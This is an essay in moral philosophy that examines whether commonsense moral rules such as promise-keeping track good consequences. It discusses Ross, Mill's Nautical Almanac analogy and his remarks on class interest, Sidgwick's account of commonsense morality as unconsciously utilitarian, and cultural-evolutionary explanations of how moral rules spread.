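# Do Commonsense Moral Rules Track Good Consequences? Utilitarian and Cultural-Evolutionary Arguments

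## What it means for a moral rule to track good consequences

Commonsense morality is the set of moral rules and judgements that most members of a society accept without deriving them from a theory. People learn young to keep promises, tell the truth and not steal, usually without being told what following these rules achieves. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether the rules nevertheless serve human welfare. More recently, theorists of cultural evolution, who study how a population's beliefs and practices change as people copy some of them more than others, have contributed accounts of how moral rules spread and why they last.

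The biographical article *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* retells a case that the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave in 1930. Ted has promised to help Ed bring in his harvest, which would produce 1,000 units of good. Ted then finds that he could produce 1,001 by helping Belinda, to whom he has promised nothing. Most people think that Ted should keep his word. Ross agreed, and counted the case as evidence against any theory on which Ted should help Belinda instead.

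Ross was asking about Ted's act, but we can also ask what would show that the rule "keep your promises" is a good one. We could add up what promise-keeping does for farmers over many harvests, or compare the rule with a laxer one. A historian might investigate how the rule arose. A sceptic might doubt that Ted's estimate of the units is reliable. These are different questions and can have different answers, so we need to define the terms first.

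### Norms, utilitarianism, and two jobs for a moral theory

A commonsense moral rule is usually also a norm, a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and usually enforce. Enforcement need not be official. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists correction, gossip, ostracism and violence as forms of enforcement, and notes that children learn much of what they need to know about local norms without deliberate teaching. Norms also govern matters outside morality, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, and they can be unfair or unreasonable. So the fact that a group enforces a norm does not show that the norm does anyone any good.

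Whether a moral rule tracks good consequences depends on what counts as good. In most of this debate the standard comes from utilitarianism, the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. The classic version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* attributes to Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, applies this test to single acts. An act is right if and only if the total good it does for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act open to the agent. The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" misstates this test, because a policy can benefit most people and still lower total welfare. If ninety people gain one unit each and ten others lose a hundred units each, the total falls by 910 units.

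Other philosophers apply the test to rules. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker 2020) defines rule-consequentialism as the view that an act is permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it. Philosophers also disagree about whether welfare is pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods, though this seems to make little difference to the argument over promises or theft.

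A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right, whereas a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do, and the two can differ. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that a whole family of objections to utilitarianism fails because the objectors confuse them. One familiar objection is that nobody can work out all the effects of everything they might do. This is true, but an act can meet the utilitarian criterion without anyone having worked out its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with investing. An investment is good because of its total return, yet the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund and forecast nothing. In the same way, total welfare might determine whether Ted's choice is right, even though he would do best to act on the rule "keep your promises".

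### Four claims

The statement that commonsense rules track good consequences can mean at least four things.

- The tendency claim: commonsense rules on the whole do more good than harm.
- The best-rules claim: no available alternative rules would do better.
- The origin claim: the rules exist because of their good effects.
- The reliance claim: a person does better by following the rules than by calculating case by case.

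These four claims are easy to confuse. The usual mistake is to start from the tendency claim, which is the easiest to make plausible, and then assume one of the others, though none of them follows from it.

A rule can do more good than harm even when a better rule is available. An absolute ban on lying, for example, does more good than harm because it lets people rely on what others say. But a ban that allowed people to mislead a would-be murderer would keep nearly all of that benefit and also save some lives. Sidgwick drew this distinction in *Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that the utilitarian need not prove that existing rules promote happiness more than any others would, and has only to show that each has some "manifest felicific tendency", meaning a tendency to produce happiness. He added that a perfect match would be an embarrassment, since adopting utilitarianism would then change nothing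 in practice. Sidgwick's standard is weaker than the tendency claim, which says that a rule does more good than harm overall. A rule may promote happiness in some respect and still do more harm than good, so anyone who defends the tendency claim has to count the harms too.

Either the origin claim or the tendency claim can be true of a rule when the other is false. A village might stop fishing for a month each spring because of a legend about a drowned saint. If the month happens to fall in the spawning season and the fish stocks recover, the rule does good, but its good effects had no part in producing it. If neighbouring villages then notice the full nets and adopt the custom, its good effects explain why it spread, though not why it began. A defender of the origin claim therefore has to say whether it is about how rules begin or how they spread. It looks weak as a claim about how they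 begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, following the social theorist Jon Elster, holds that even where a norm is a means to some goal, that is usually not why it emerged.

Conversely, a rule that arose because it did good may now do harm, so showing that it was useful in the past doesn't prove that it is useful today. Sidgwick reports the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart's observation that societies with little commerce commonly condemn lending money at interest, because lenders there typically profit from someone's desperation. Even if such a ban arose because it protected the poor, in an economy where people borrow to fit out ships and open workshops it would prevent loans that leave both sides better off.

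The claim about the rules' origin also doesn't require that anyone had the good effects in mind. Adam Smith, as Sidgwick quotes him, believed that the qualities people approve of are always useful or agreeable, but denied that people approve of them mainly because they see their usefulness. Sidgwick himself did not claim that people had ordinarily worked out their rules from foreseen advantages. He thought the historical record suggested the opposite, because the further back he looked, the less aware people seemed to be of the link between rules and happiness.

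The reliance claim compares using a rule with choosing acts by their expected value. As Hooker explains, an act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In his example an act has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3, so its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. Someone deciding in this way has to know which acts are open, what each might lead to, what those outcomes are worth and how likely they are. Finding this out may take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Small errors also matter. If the true chances in Hooker's example were 35 and 65 per cent, the expected value would be −0.2, and an agent who wanted to do the act could easily persuade himself that the chance of the good outcome was 40 per cent.

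So the reliance claim may hold even for mediocre rules, if unaided judgement is worse. It can also fail for good rules. "Do not move an injured person" is a sound rule for a crowd of bystanders, but a trauma surgeon among them may do better to ignore it. How far the claim holds presumably depends on who is calculating, what they are calculating, and how much time they have.

### Good for whom, and compared with what

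Whether a rule has good consequences depends on whose welfare counts. People can weigh costs and benefits for one person, a firm, a tribe or the world, and a rule that does well for one of these may do badly for another.

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth Maximizing Norms*, proposed that people in a close-knit group tend to develop wealth-maximising norms for everyday problems. He calls a group close-knit when its members' continuing dealings give each of them power over the others and information about them. His hypothesis is a bold version of the best-rules claim, but it covers only the members' wealth. Wealth is at best a rough guide to their welfare, since the same sum matters more to a poor member than to a rich one. The hypothesis also leaves out everyone outside the group. Fishermen who drive every stranger off their bay might be following the norm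 that makes them richest, but evidence about their incomes would not show whether the norm is good once the strangers are counted too.

Utilitarians count the consequences for all sentient beings, including animals. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, and he took Bentham and Mill to agree. A custom that obliges a host to slaughter a lamb for every visitor may be excellent for hosts and visitors, but whether its consequences are good overall may still depend on the harm to the lambs. Future people also count equally, though one's effects on them are less certain.

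Counting future people complicates the assessment of rules about marriage and children, because these rules affect how many people there will be. Sidgwick concluded that a utilitarian should favour population growth up to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. If a norm of large families took a society from 1,000 people with an average happiness of 10 to 1,500 with an average of 8, total happiness would rise from 10,000 to 12,000, so the norm would pass Sidgwick's test even though the average person would be worse off. This matters for any theory that measures a rule's success by the growth of the groups that follow it, because such growth may raise total welfare, lower average welfare, or do both.

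To judge a rule, we also need something to compare it with. One baseline is having no rule at all. If nobody recognised promises, Ed could not have counted on Ted and might have planted less. Almost any workable rule about promises looks good by that comparison, which is one reason the tendency claim is easy to defend.

Comparing a rule with a rival is a harder test. Suppose that Ted's neighbours all adopted the rule of breaking a promise whenever they could see a gain of one unit in doing so. A thousand breaches would bring a thousand extra units. But if they deterred one farmer from making an agreement worth 1,000 units, that would cancel the gain, and a second lost agreement would leave the neighbourhood worse off. The example shows how a rule can be better than its rival even though each departure from it, taken alone, appears to bring a small gain. It does not answer Ross, whose figures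 for Ted's single act are supposed to include every effect already. The rival also has to be a rule that people could learn, remember and enforce, and the best-rules claim is hard to assess largely because nobody has a list of the rules that meet this condition.

The remaining baseline is individual judgement, and the comparison depends on whether one person or everyone relies on it. Hooker argues that if people knew that others might steal or break a promise after convincing themselves it was for the best, they would put much of their effort into protecting themselves and would hardly dare to cooperate over time. This is a strong reason against a society where everyone is known to judge this way, but a weaker one against a single person who does so discreetly, because that person can still benefit from the trust that other people's rule-following sustains.

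### Who holds which claim

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill accepted the tendency and reliance claims, and compared received rules to the almanac that sailors take to sea already calculated. He rejected the best-rules claim because he thought philosophers could easily improve on the received code "even now, on many subjects". Sidgwick took a similar position and described commonsense morality as unconsciously utilitarian. David Hume went further on origins, tracing moral approval itself to the perception of usefulness.

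The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Fatal Conceit*, defended a different kind of origin claim. He argued that rules spread because the groups that happened to have them prospered and displaced others, whether or not anyone understood why. He denied that spreading this way makes the rules good, but he thought it puts the burden of proof on reformers. The reliance claim has the widest support. According to Hooker, virtually all consequentialists agree that the best decision procedure consists largely of dispositions to follow commonsense rules.

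Some utilitarians argue that people should rely on their moral intuitions because of how those intuitions arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites R. M. Hare for the idea that most people should usually follow their moral intuitions because these evolved to produce acts that maximise utility, at least in likely circumstances. Evolutionary critics attack this inference with debunking arguments, which aim to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not depend on whether it is true. Such a critic can accept that keeping promises does good but deny that people's strong conviction about it is evidence that it does.

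## Mill: received rules as a record of what actions lead to

Mill thought that people's moral convictions are evidence about consequences, because those convictions come partly from experience of consequences. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* he argued that people have been learning throughout history what different kinds of action lead to, and that the rules they teach their children record what they have learned.

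### The argument from past experience

Mill was replying to the objection that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how an action will affect the general happiness.

Mill answered that one might as well say that Christians cannot live by the Bible because they have no time to read both Testaments before every act. Christians can read them beforehand, and humanity has had "the whole past duration of the human species" to study consequences. A man tempted to take his neighbour's property does not have to work out whether theft makes people unhappy, because earlier generations found out. Mill added that if people agreed that happiness was the test of morality, they would teach the young what they had learned and enforce it through law and opinion. He concluded that the beliefs earlier generations handed down are the rules of morality for most people, and for the philosopher too until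 he finds better ones.

Mill needs to explain why moral rules would record what makes people happy when most people have never agreed that happiness is the test of morality. In chapter 1, he attributed whatever consistency moral beliefs have mainly to "the tacit influence of a standard not recognised". He argued that people like and dislike things largely according to how they suppose those things affect their happiness, and inferred that utility had a large share in forming moral doctrines, even those of people who scorn it. This is a partial version of the origin claim, but "their happiness" is ambiguous. It could mean everyone's happiness, or only the happiness of the people who had most say over the rules.

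Mill called the resulting rules secondary principles, because they stand between the principle of utility and particular acts. He compared them to the signposts that a traveller uses even when he knows his destination, and to the *Nautical Almanac*, which sailors take to sea already calculated. He wrote that the received code is "by no means of divine right", and that people can go on improving it indefinitely because they still have much to learn about the effects of actions. But he objected to skipping over the rules altogether and testing each act directly against the principle of utility.

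This is a convincing reply to the objection about time. Mill has to show only that a person in a hurry does better with the rules than without them, which is the reliance claim, and even rough rules could meet that standard. His examples are less helpful for judging how reliable custom is in general. He chose murder and theft, and remarked that a man considering for the first time whether they are harmful would not find the question very puzzling. We hardly need the experience of the species to recognize harm that obvious. The examples are therefore little evidence of how well people have learned from experience about matters such as divorce, inheritance or obedience to parents, where we do need it.

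### What the first principle is for

Mill thought that people who normally follow secondary principles need to consult the principle of utility itself only when those principles conflict. In an example from Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), you have promised to meet a friend for tea at four, and then your boss asks to see you urgently about another employee's welfare. If nothing else in ordinary morality settles which duty comes first, you can ask which choice would do more good.

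Mill thought utilitarianism had an advantage because it can use utility to decide between conflicting rules. Where several moral laws each claim independent authority, he argued, people who face a conflict either appeal to utility without admitting it or follow their own desires. His critics feared that utilitarians would follow their desires too, and would see great utility in breaking a rule whenever they felt tempted. Mill replied that every sane moral doctrine recognises conflicting considerations, and so lets dishonest people make excuses. This is true, but utilitarianism may make excuses easier, because someone who is allowed to appeal to the general happiness whenever two rules conflict has a motive to find conflicts.

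Mill thought that a lie that gets someone out of a momentary embarrassment also weakens the liar's own sensitivity to truth and, a little, everyone's ability to rely on what others say. He believed that civilisation depends on that reliance more than on anything else one could name. He still allowed exceptions, chiefly where only a denial will keep information from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, and so save a person from great and undeserved harm. He wanted people to recognise such exceptions openly and define their limits, so that the exceptions would not spread.

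The principle of utility therefore settles conflicts, sets the limits of exceptions and guides the revision of the rules. Crisp thinks Mill exaggerated when he confined the principle to settling conflicts, since Mill also hoped that a direct wish to promote the general good would become one of people's habitual motives.

### How the *Nautical Almanac* earned its authority

Mill's comparison suggests that moral rules deserve the kind of trust sailors gave their nautical tables. Whether the rules deserve it depends on how the tables became trustworthy.

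The *Nautical Almanac*, first published for the year 1767, allowed sailors to find their longitude, or how far east or west they were, without an accurate clock. Wepster (2012) explains the method in *Precomputed lunar distance tables*. The moon circles the earth relative to the stars in 27.3 days, so its position among them shows the time, like the hand of a clock. A navigator measured the angle between the moon and a star, looked up the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur, and compared it with his local time. Each hour of difference meant 15 degrees of longitude.

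People had tested the theory behind the tables. Newton's account of the moon's motion was not accurate enough for navigation, but in 1753 the German astronomer Tobias Mayer published tables that were accurate enough. James Bradley, the Astronomer Royal, confirmed the accuracy of an improved version. Nevil Maskelyne, who later founded the almanac, then tried Mayer's method on a voyage to the Atlantic island of St Helena in 1761. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?*, his longitude was wrong by one and a half degrees, while dead reckoning, the traditional method of estimating a position from speed and heading, gave errors of up to ten. At that latitude, one and a half degrees is about 160 kilometres, and ten degrees is more than 1,000.

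Maskelyne also hired two people, known as computers, to calculate each half of the year, and a "comparer" to correct their mistakes (Colonial Williamsburg, *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades*). Their work cut the navigator's calculation from four hours to thirty minutes, the kind of saving Mill had in mind. They had to produce new tables every year, because those for 1773 would not have been accurate in 1774. From the 1777 edition on, they used a version of Mayer's tables that Charles Mason had improved. The system still had failures. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics and satirists later attacked the almanac's accuracy, and that an Act of 1818 put it under new management.

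### Which of these features custom has

Commonsense morality has no counterpart to Mayer's theory. Nobody worked out "keep your promises" from a general account of what makes people happy, and Mill didn't suppose that anybody had. Commonsense morality is more like dead reckoning, a practical method that sailors used long before they had good lunar tables and, as Royal Museums Greenwich notes, kept using for some time afterwards. Mill's reply to the objection about time would still work with this analogy, because dead reckoning is much better than guessing. But dead reckoning can be 1,000 kilometres out, so the analogy would give us less reason to trust the received code on any particular point.

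Custom also lacks a clear test of success. Maskelyne could measure his error because his ship reached an island whose position did not depend on his tables. A society that forbids divorce for three centuries has no such independent check. Its people end up happy to some degree, but nobody knows how happy they would have been under a different rule. Wepster notes that a captain needs at least three chronometers, the accurate sea clocks that eventually replaced the lunar method. With one, he gets no warning when it goes wrong, and with two, he can't tell which is wrong. Similarly, a society that has only ever had one rule about marriage has nothing to compare it with, so it gets no warning if the rule is a bad one.

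Millions of people over many generations have accepted the same moral rules, but their agreement is little evidence that the rules are good. The comparer could catch slips in calculation, but not an error in Mayer's tables, because both computers would have copied it and their results would have matched. In much the same way, people who learned a rule from the same parents, priests and schoolbooks will agree if they copied it accurately, whether or not the rule is good.

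The sense of obligation makes moral rules even harder to correct. As Crisp observes, people feel morally bound by customary rules but not by rules of navigation. The feeling is useful because it stops most people from even considering murder. But while a captain who runs aground blames his tables, someone who suffers from obeying a moral rule may think that being good requires the suffering, instead of blaming the rule.

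Experience could check some rules, because the harm they produce is quick, visible and easy to trace, and falls on people who can do something about it. If the sellers in a market town start giving short weight, buyers will notice within weeks and take their business elsewhere, and the town will learn to value honest measures. But suppose the same town expects parents to beat disobedient children. Any harm may show only decades later, mixed with the effects of everything else in those children's lives, and the children have no say in the rule. Experience could therefore teach the town almost nothing about whether beating children is harmful.

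People can learn what a custom leads to by comparing themselves with neighbours who live differently, or by comparing life before and after a reform, though in both cases other things will differ too. They can also learn from complaints, if the people a custom harms are free to speak and somebody has a reason to listen. Without any of these, the age of a custom adds very little to the case for it. On this account, Mill's argument is fairly strong for the rules against theft, violence and fraud among people who deal with one another as rough equals, but weak for rules about children, outsiders and social rank.

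### Whether the rules help to define what is right

Philosophers also disagree about the role of secondary principles in Mill's theory. As Crisp reports, J. O. Urmson argued in 1953 that Mill considers an act right when it accords with a correct moral rule, and a rule correct when people's recognition of it promotes happiness. Crisp himself reads Mill as an act utilitarian, for whom an act is right if it produces the most happiness and rules only help people find such acts.

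The two readings imply different verdicts on Ted, the farmer in Ross's example who could do one more unit of good by breaking his promise. On Urmson's reading, Mill could say that Ted would act wrongly by breaking it, because a rule requiring people to keep promises makes valuable agreements possible. On Crisp's reading, breaking the promise would be right if it really would do more good once every effect was counted. Mill would still advise Ted to keep his word, because someone in his position can hardly ever know whether it would.

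Urmson relied partly on Mill's statement that right actions "tend" to promote happiness. He argued that Mill must have meant kinds of action, because drinking alcohol may tend to cheer people up, but a particular glass either does so or doesn't. Crisp replies that Bentham, whose work Mill knew thoroughly, often wrote of the tendency of a single act. Other passages in the chapter support Urmson better. Mill defined the standard of morality as the rules whose observance would secure the happiest possible existence for everyone. He also wrote that people are obliged to refrain from some acts that might do good in the particular case because acts of that class would do harm if people generally did them.

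Crisp takes this last remark to concern how people should think, and a letter Mill wrote to the logician John Venn in 1872 supports this reading. Mill told Venn that an action should be tested by its own consequences, not by what would follow if everyone did the same. He added that asking what would follow if everyone did it is usually our only way to discover the tendency of the particular act. The letter seems to settle what Mill thought in 1872, though it makes his definition of the standard of morality look careless. The rules are still more than casual tips. Crisp thinks "rules of thumb" is a slightly misleading name for them, because nobody decides against killing his boss by reflecting that killing has usually turned out badly.

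The almanac argument depends little on this dispute. On Urmson's reading, the correct rules are those whose recognition promotes happiness, and a received rule may not be one of them. The received code is therefore only evidence of which rules are best, just as on the other reading it is only evidence of which acts are best.

### Class interest and the subjection of women

In *On Liberty* (1859), published two years before *Utilitarianism*, Mill had already given a much less flattering account of where moral rules come from. He wrote that hardly any two countries have the same rules, yet people everywhere find their own self-evident because custom makes them feel natural. In his view, opinions about conduct come sometimes from reason, often from prejudice, envy or contempt, and most commonly from self-interest. Wherever one class is dominant, much of the country's morality reflects that class's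 interests and its sense of superiority. His examples include the morality between Spartans and the Helots they held in bondage, planters and slaves, princes and subjects, and men and women.

In *On Liberty*, Mill traced moral feelings only partly to class interest. He allowed that the general interests of society also had "a share, and a large one" in forming them, which is close to what he said in *Utilitarianism* about the large share of utility. But he added, as he did not in the almanac passage, that sympathies and antipathies with little or no connection to society's interests had been just as powerful.

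Mill returned to the subject in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he argued that the legal subordination of women to men was wrong and should be replaced by perfect equality. He observed that the burden of proof normally lies with those who defend a restriction or a privilege. He offered to waive this advantage and let custom count against him, unless he could show that the custom existed for reasons other than its soundness. Hayek would later place the burden of proof on reformers.

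Mill argued that the prevalence of a practice is good evidence for it only if people adopted or kept it as a means to some worthwhile end, and had learned from experience how best to achieve that end. If societies had tried government by women, equality and various mixtures, and had then settled on the rule of men because everyone fared better under it, its prevalence would be some evidence that it was once the best arrangement. Even then, the circumstances that made it best might have passed.

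In Mill's view, no society had tried the alternatives to men's rule over women, so experience could not have shown which was best. Men had held women in bondage from the earliest times because men were stronger, and the law turned this physical advantage into a legal right. He did not think the long survival of this arrangement counted in its favour, since people who gain legal power through force rarely lose it until the force passes to others. He noted that absolute monarchy had lasted in most of the great nations of Europe, although some of the most prosperous communities had done without it. This example also shows a risk in relying on comparison between neighbours, because a king has little reason to learn from a free republic even if its success is plain to see.

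Mill can hold both views only if he gives up any general presumption in favour of received rules. He would have to say that a rule is evidence of what promotes happiness to the extent that the people it burdens have been able to influence it. The rule about promises does well by this standard. Nearly everyone both makes promises and relies on them, so the people who shape the rule are also bound and protected by it. In the pairs that Mill listed in *On Liberty*, by contrast, one party gives orders and the other obeys, and they seldom change places.

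Mill would also have to apply his test from *The Subjection of Women* loosely. No society that we know of compared life with promises to life without them and then chose promises, so strictly requiring such trials would rule out much of the morality he wanted to keep. His phrase about practices that people "afterwards kept up" for good ends allows a somewhat looser test. People may have kept up the rule about promises because they repeatedly saw what happened when someone broke one.

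A harder problem is that a single rule can be partly sound and partly unsound. This is true even of "Do not steal", which looks like one of the safest rules in the code. Mill described how slave-owners bound themselves to protect one another's possessions, including slaves. In such a society, the rule against stealing forbids helping a slave to escape. The owners may well have learned from experience that theft does harm, but they also had the power to decide what counted as theft.

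None of this makes case-by-case calculation a better guide. A slave-owner or a husband who calculated for himself would probably favour himself at least as much as custom did. Mill attacked the rule that wives must obey and proposed equality as the rule for everyone to learn in its place, rather than asking each husband to work out, on each occasion, whether his wife's obedience would make them both happier.

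## Sidgwick: commonsense morality as unconscious utilitarianism

Mill's argument depends on how people came by their moral rules, which few people recorded. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Cambridge philosopher Sidgwick used evidence that is easier to get. He examined when people in his time thought a rule was binding, when they excused someone from it, how strongly they condemned a breach, and what they turned to when the rule gave no clear answer. He found that considerations of happiness would set roughly the same limits, and he called commonsense morality "at least unconsciously Utilitarian".

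### The cumulative argument

Hume had persuaded Sidgwick that every quality people commonly call a virtue brings pleasure, directly or indirectly. But this is only a loose match between virtue and usefulness, since someone could agree that honesty is generally useful and still deny that usefulness determines when we ought to be honest. Sidgwick therefore went into detail, and argued that several kinds of agreement between commonsense morality and utilitarianism make a stronger case together than any does alone.

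In Sidgwick's view, utility supports the received rules, the exceptions people ordinarily allow, and their sense of which duties matter most. When a rule is too vague to apply, or two rules conflict, people decide between the possible answers by asking what each would lead to. Two people who read a rule differently will each argue that their reading is more useful, even if both insist that the rule is self-evident. When opinion within a country is sharply divided, both sides usually have strong reasons based on happiness. When two societies have different moral codes, usually either the same actions have different effects in each, or people in one society foresee the effects less well or care less about them.

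The detail matters here, as it does when comparing maps. We learn little about how two mapmakers worked if both show a coast to the west, but if their maps agree on every small inlet, they probably surveyed the same shore.

Sidgwick did not expect common sense and utilitarianism to agree perfectly. He thought utilitarianism should develop out of common sense as a science develops out of the trained instinct of a craft. A brewer may know from habit how warm to keep the vat, but a chemist who can explain why that temperature works can also tell him when to change it.

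Critics had pointed out that people do not praise qualities in proportion to their usefulness. Sidgwick quotes one who thought that the selfish instinct to accumulate wealth did more for the world than the generous instinct to give it away, though nobody calls greed a virtue. Sidgwick answered that we praise a quality to get more of it, so a utilitarian should ask how useful the praise would be. People will go on wanting money without being praised for it. When self-interest is too weak, as in a man who drinks away his wages, people do praise it and call it prudence.

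This seems right about greed, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because a useful quality now fits the thesis whether or not people praise it. To apply the reply fairly, we would need separate evidence that the quality is already common enough. Sidgwick was more cautious about humility. He admitted that nobody benefits from underrating himself, and thought that people overlook the bad effects of excessive humility because arrogance is much more common and more disagreeable.

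### Promises, lies and punishments

Sidgwick thought that a promise matters because of the expectations it creates. People can plan only if they can rely on one another, so in ordinary cases almost no advantage outweighs the harm of breaking a definite promise. On a rival view, the duty to keep a promise comes simply from having given one's word. The two views differ about a man who swears off drink and then has a beer. He has broken his word as completely as a builder who abandons a half-finished house, but most people condemn the builder far more. Sidgwick thought this was because the builder has let down someone who relied on him, while the drinker has only set a bad example.

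The usual exceptions to promise-keeping fit this account too. If circumstances have changed greatly since the promise, breaking it no longer disappoints the expectations it created. People don't hold a man to a promise obtained by fraud or unlawful force, and doing so would reward fraud and force. They are inclined to release him if keeping his word would hurt the person he gave it to. If it would hurt only himself, they begin to doubt the duty when the harm would be extreme.

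Sidgwick also used expectations to explain why some claims are stronger than others. Disappointing someone does more harm if they felt sure of getting what they expected, and far more if everyone regards the expectation as reasonable, because then everyone who hears of it feels less secure. An employer who withholds agreed wages therefore does more harm than one who stops giving a customary Christmas present of equal value, and most people would call only the withholding of wages an injustice.

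Mill had recommended exceptions to the rule against lying, to thwart criminals and to spare the dangerously ill. Sidgwick treated these exceptions as evidence that commonsense morality is unconsciously utilitarian, because people who have never read Mill also hesitate to insist on the truth in such cases. He thought the hesitation was significant too, because most people seemed to him as unsure about such lies as a utilitarian should be. Deceiving a criminal protects the community, but a single lie can weaken the liar's habit of truthfulness and set a bad example, so a utilitarian cannot be sure that it is right.

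People also disagree about what truthfulness requires. In an example from *Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton 2025), a parent wants to replace his children's carer with someone he thinks would do the job better. He tells her that his schedule has changed, which is true, and lets her infer wrongly that this is why he no longer needs her. He has done his duty if it is only to say true things, but not if he must also avoid causing false beliefs that he can foresee. Sidgwick observed that people are often half-willing to give up one of these requirements where complete frankness would do harm, as the ordinary rules of politeness show.

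Sidgwick's evidence about punishment is less convincing. He noted that after a railway accident the public demands severe punishment for negligence it would have thought trivial if nothing had happened. He took this to show that people agree in practice with the utilitarian view that punishment exists to prevent harm. But a signalman who dozes off is just as dangerous on a night when no train comes, and punishing him would do about as much to keep other signalmen awake. If people were trying to prevent harm, they would be nearly as severe with him on the quiet night, so anger at the deaths better explains the difference.

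### Differences between roles and between societies

Sidgwick noticed that people adjust their standards to a person's occupation. They expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest. They value candour in most people but expect little of it from a diplomat, who has secrets to keep, and they don't expect a tradesman to point out the defects in his goods. The utilitarian explanation fits the diplomat well, since a state that could keep no secrets would find it hard to negotiate. It fits the tradesman poorly, because a dealer's silence about a lame horse may not serve the general happiness, and buyers may have stopped expecting candour only because they so rarely get it.

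Sidgwick took examples of moral differences between societies from Dugald Stewart, whose explanation of bans on lending at interest he also used. Stewart opposed utilitarianism, so he had no motive to exaggerate its agreement with commonsense morality. He reported that South Sea Islanders regarded theft as a very minor offence, and explained that they needed little or no labour to support life. Theft does little damage when the victim can easily replace what was taken. Stewart also observed that people justify or excuse private killing where the law is bad at punishing crime, presumably because the fear of revenge then deters some crimes that the courts do not.

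Sidgwick's favourite cases were those where the people who held a rule could not have given the utilitarian reason for it. Aristotle recorded that the Greeks confined the virtue of courage to dangers in war. Sidgwick explained this by the conditions of the time, when invasion threatened states more often and an individual's happiness depended more on the fate of his state. Aristotle gives no such explanation, and on Sidgwick's account the Greeks admired the courage they most needed without asking why.

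This is why he called the utilitarianism of common sense unconscious. As he read the early history of morality, people admired a fine character as directly as any other beauty, and obeyed custom because they feared the gods. He therefore presented utilitarianism as "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality", the form towards which moral codes develop as people foresee consequences better and sympathise more widely.

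Sidgwick's examples establish less than he hoped. He had a handful of cases, each with a plausible story, but a proper test would take societies at random and count the rules that don't fit his view. He also allowed in advance that a harmful rule might exaggerate a useful sentiment, extend it to the wrong cases by a mistaken analogy, or survive from a time when it was useful. All of these certainly happen, but they give so many ways to trace a harmful rule back to something useful that it would be hard to find a rule with no such connection.

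Sidgwick's claim that codes vary with the "real or perceived effects" of actions has a further problem. A rule can closely follow people's beliefs about effects and still do harm if those beliefs are false. Parents who beat disobedient children, for instance, may believe that it does the children good. Sidgwick's correlation is therefore evidence that people care about consequences when they make moral judgements. It is also evidence that their rules have good consequences, but only where they are right about the facts.

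### Why Sidgwick would not accept the code whole

Sidgwick argued that common sense agrees widely with utility, but in the next chapter he rejected the "simple reconciliation" in which utilitarians would adopt the received code and calculate only where it was unclear.

Sidgwick began with a then widely accepted theory of how moral feelings arise. People come to dislike actions that have hurt or alarmed them and, less strongly, actions that hurt those close to them. They also learn to fear the resentment of others, especially chiefs and gods. Since people in one society have similar natures and want one another's goodwill, their likes and dislikes converge. Children then pick up these feelings from adults, and eventually nobody remembers where the feelings came from. He thought this theory partly explained many particular rules, but not the most abstract moral principles, which he thought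 reason could recognise as self-evident.

If the theory is right, the rules are only as accurate as the average person's awareness of how actions affect everyone. Sidgwick thought this awareness had always been badly incomplete. In every age, people's actions have affected far more beings than they cared about. Ordinary people have also known little about causes, so they have traced harms to the wrong source and adopted the wrong moral remedy. For instance, villagers who blamed an epidemic on an unmarried mother would have treated unmarried mothers more harshly.

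Authority introduces other errors. Where people habitually defer to rank, the wish to please superiors may distort what they call right. False religions have also influenced moral beliefs, and even a sincere religious teacher may have had unusual sensibilities that his followers turned into duties. If the founder of a sect found dancing repulsive, millions of people who would have enjoyed it harmlessly might grow up thinking it a sin.

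Sidgwick added a source of error that does not depend on ignorance. People sympathise with the feelings that prompt an action as well as with the feelings of those it affects. Someone who hears how a man was insulted may share his fury and approve of his revenge, even though the revenge does far more harm than the insult. Adam Smith had made the first kind of sympathy the main basis of moral approval. Sidgwick did not go so far, but he thought many moral judgements were a compromise between the two kinds, and that the compromise could be far from what utility required.

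This list overlaps with Mill's account of class interest, but Sidgwick mentioned subordinates' desire to please their superiors rather than the interests of the dominant class. When discussing justice, however, he did cite the claim, which Plato quotes, that laws serve the interest of rulers, and he conceded that there had usually been plausible evidence for it. He replied that the general habit of obeying the law is so valuable that it is usually best to obey even clearly harmful laws. Even if he was right, this gives us no reason to think that such laws are good.

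Sidgwick thought that competition between societies had to some extent removed the worst moral errors, because communities with ruinous morals perished, but that it could not keep morality in line with happiness. A bad moral code was only one disadvantage among many, and probably not the most important unless it was extremely bad. This was especially true in early times, when the struggle was fiercest. A tribe with cruel marriage customs could easily defeat a kinder one if it had better land or more iron.

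His other reason would hold even if competition had worked perfectly. A morality "perfectly preservative of a human community" might still be "imperfectly felicific", or poor at producing happiness. Suppose two codes would each keep a society of 1,000 people going indefinitely, but average happiness would be 3 under one and 8 under the other. A process that eliminated only the societies that collapsed would leave both codes in place. Anyone who explains moral rules by the survival of the groups that hold them therefore needs a separate argument that those groups are happy.

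Even a code that suited its society perfectly could stop doing so when conditions changed, because people would keep their old moral feelings for some time. Sidgwick thought a slight change in human nature could have the same effect. If people became a little less quarrelsome, for example, the humiliation caused by elaborate rules of deference might outweigh the injuries the rules prevented by discouraging fights.

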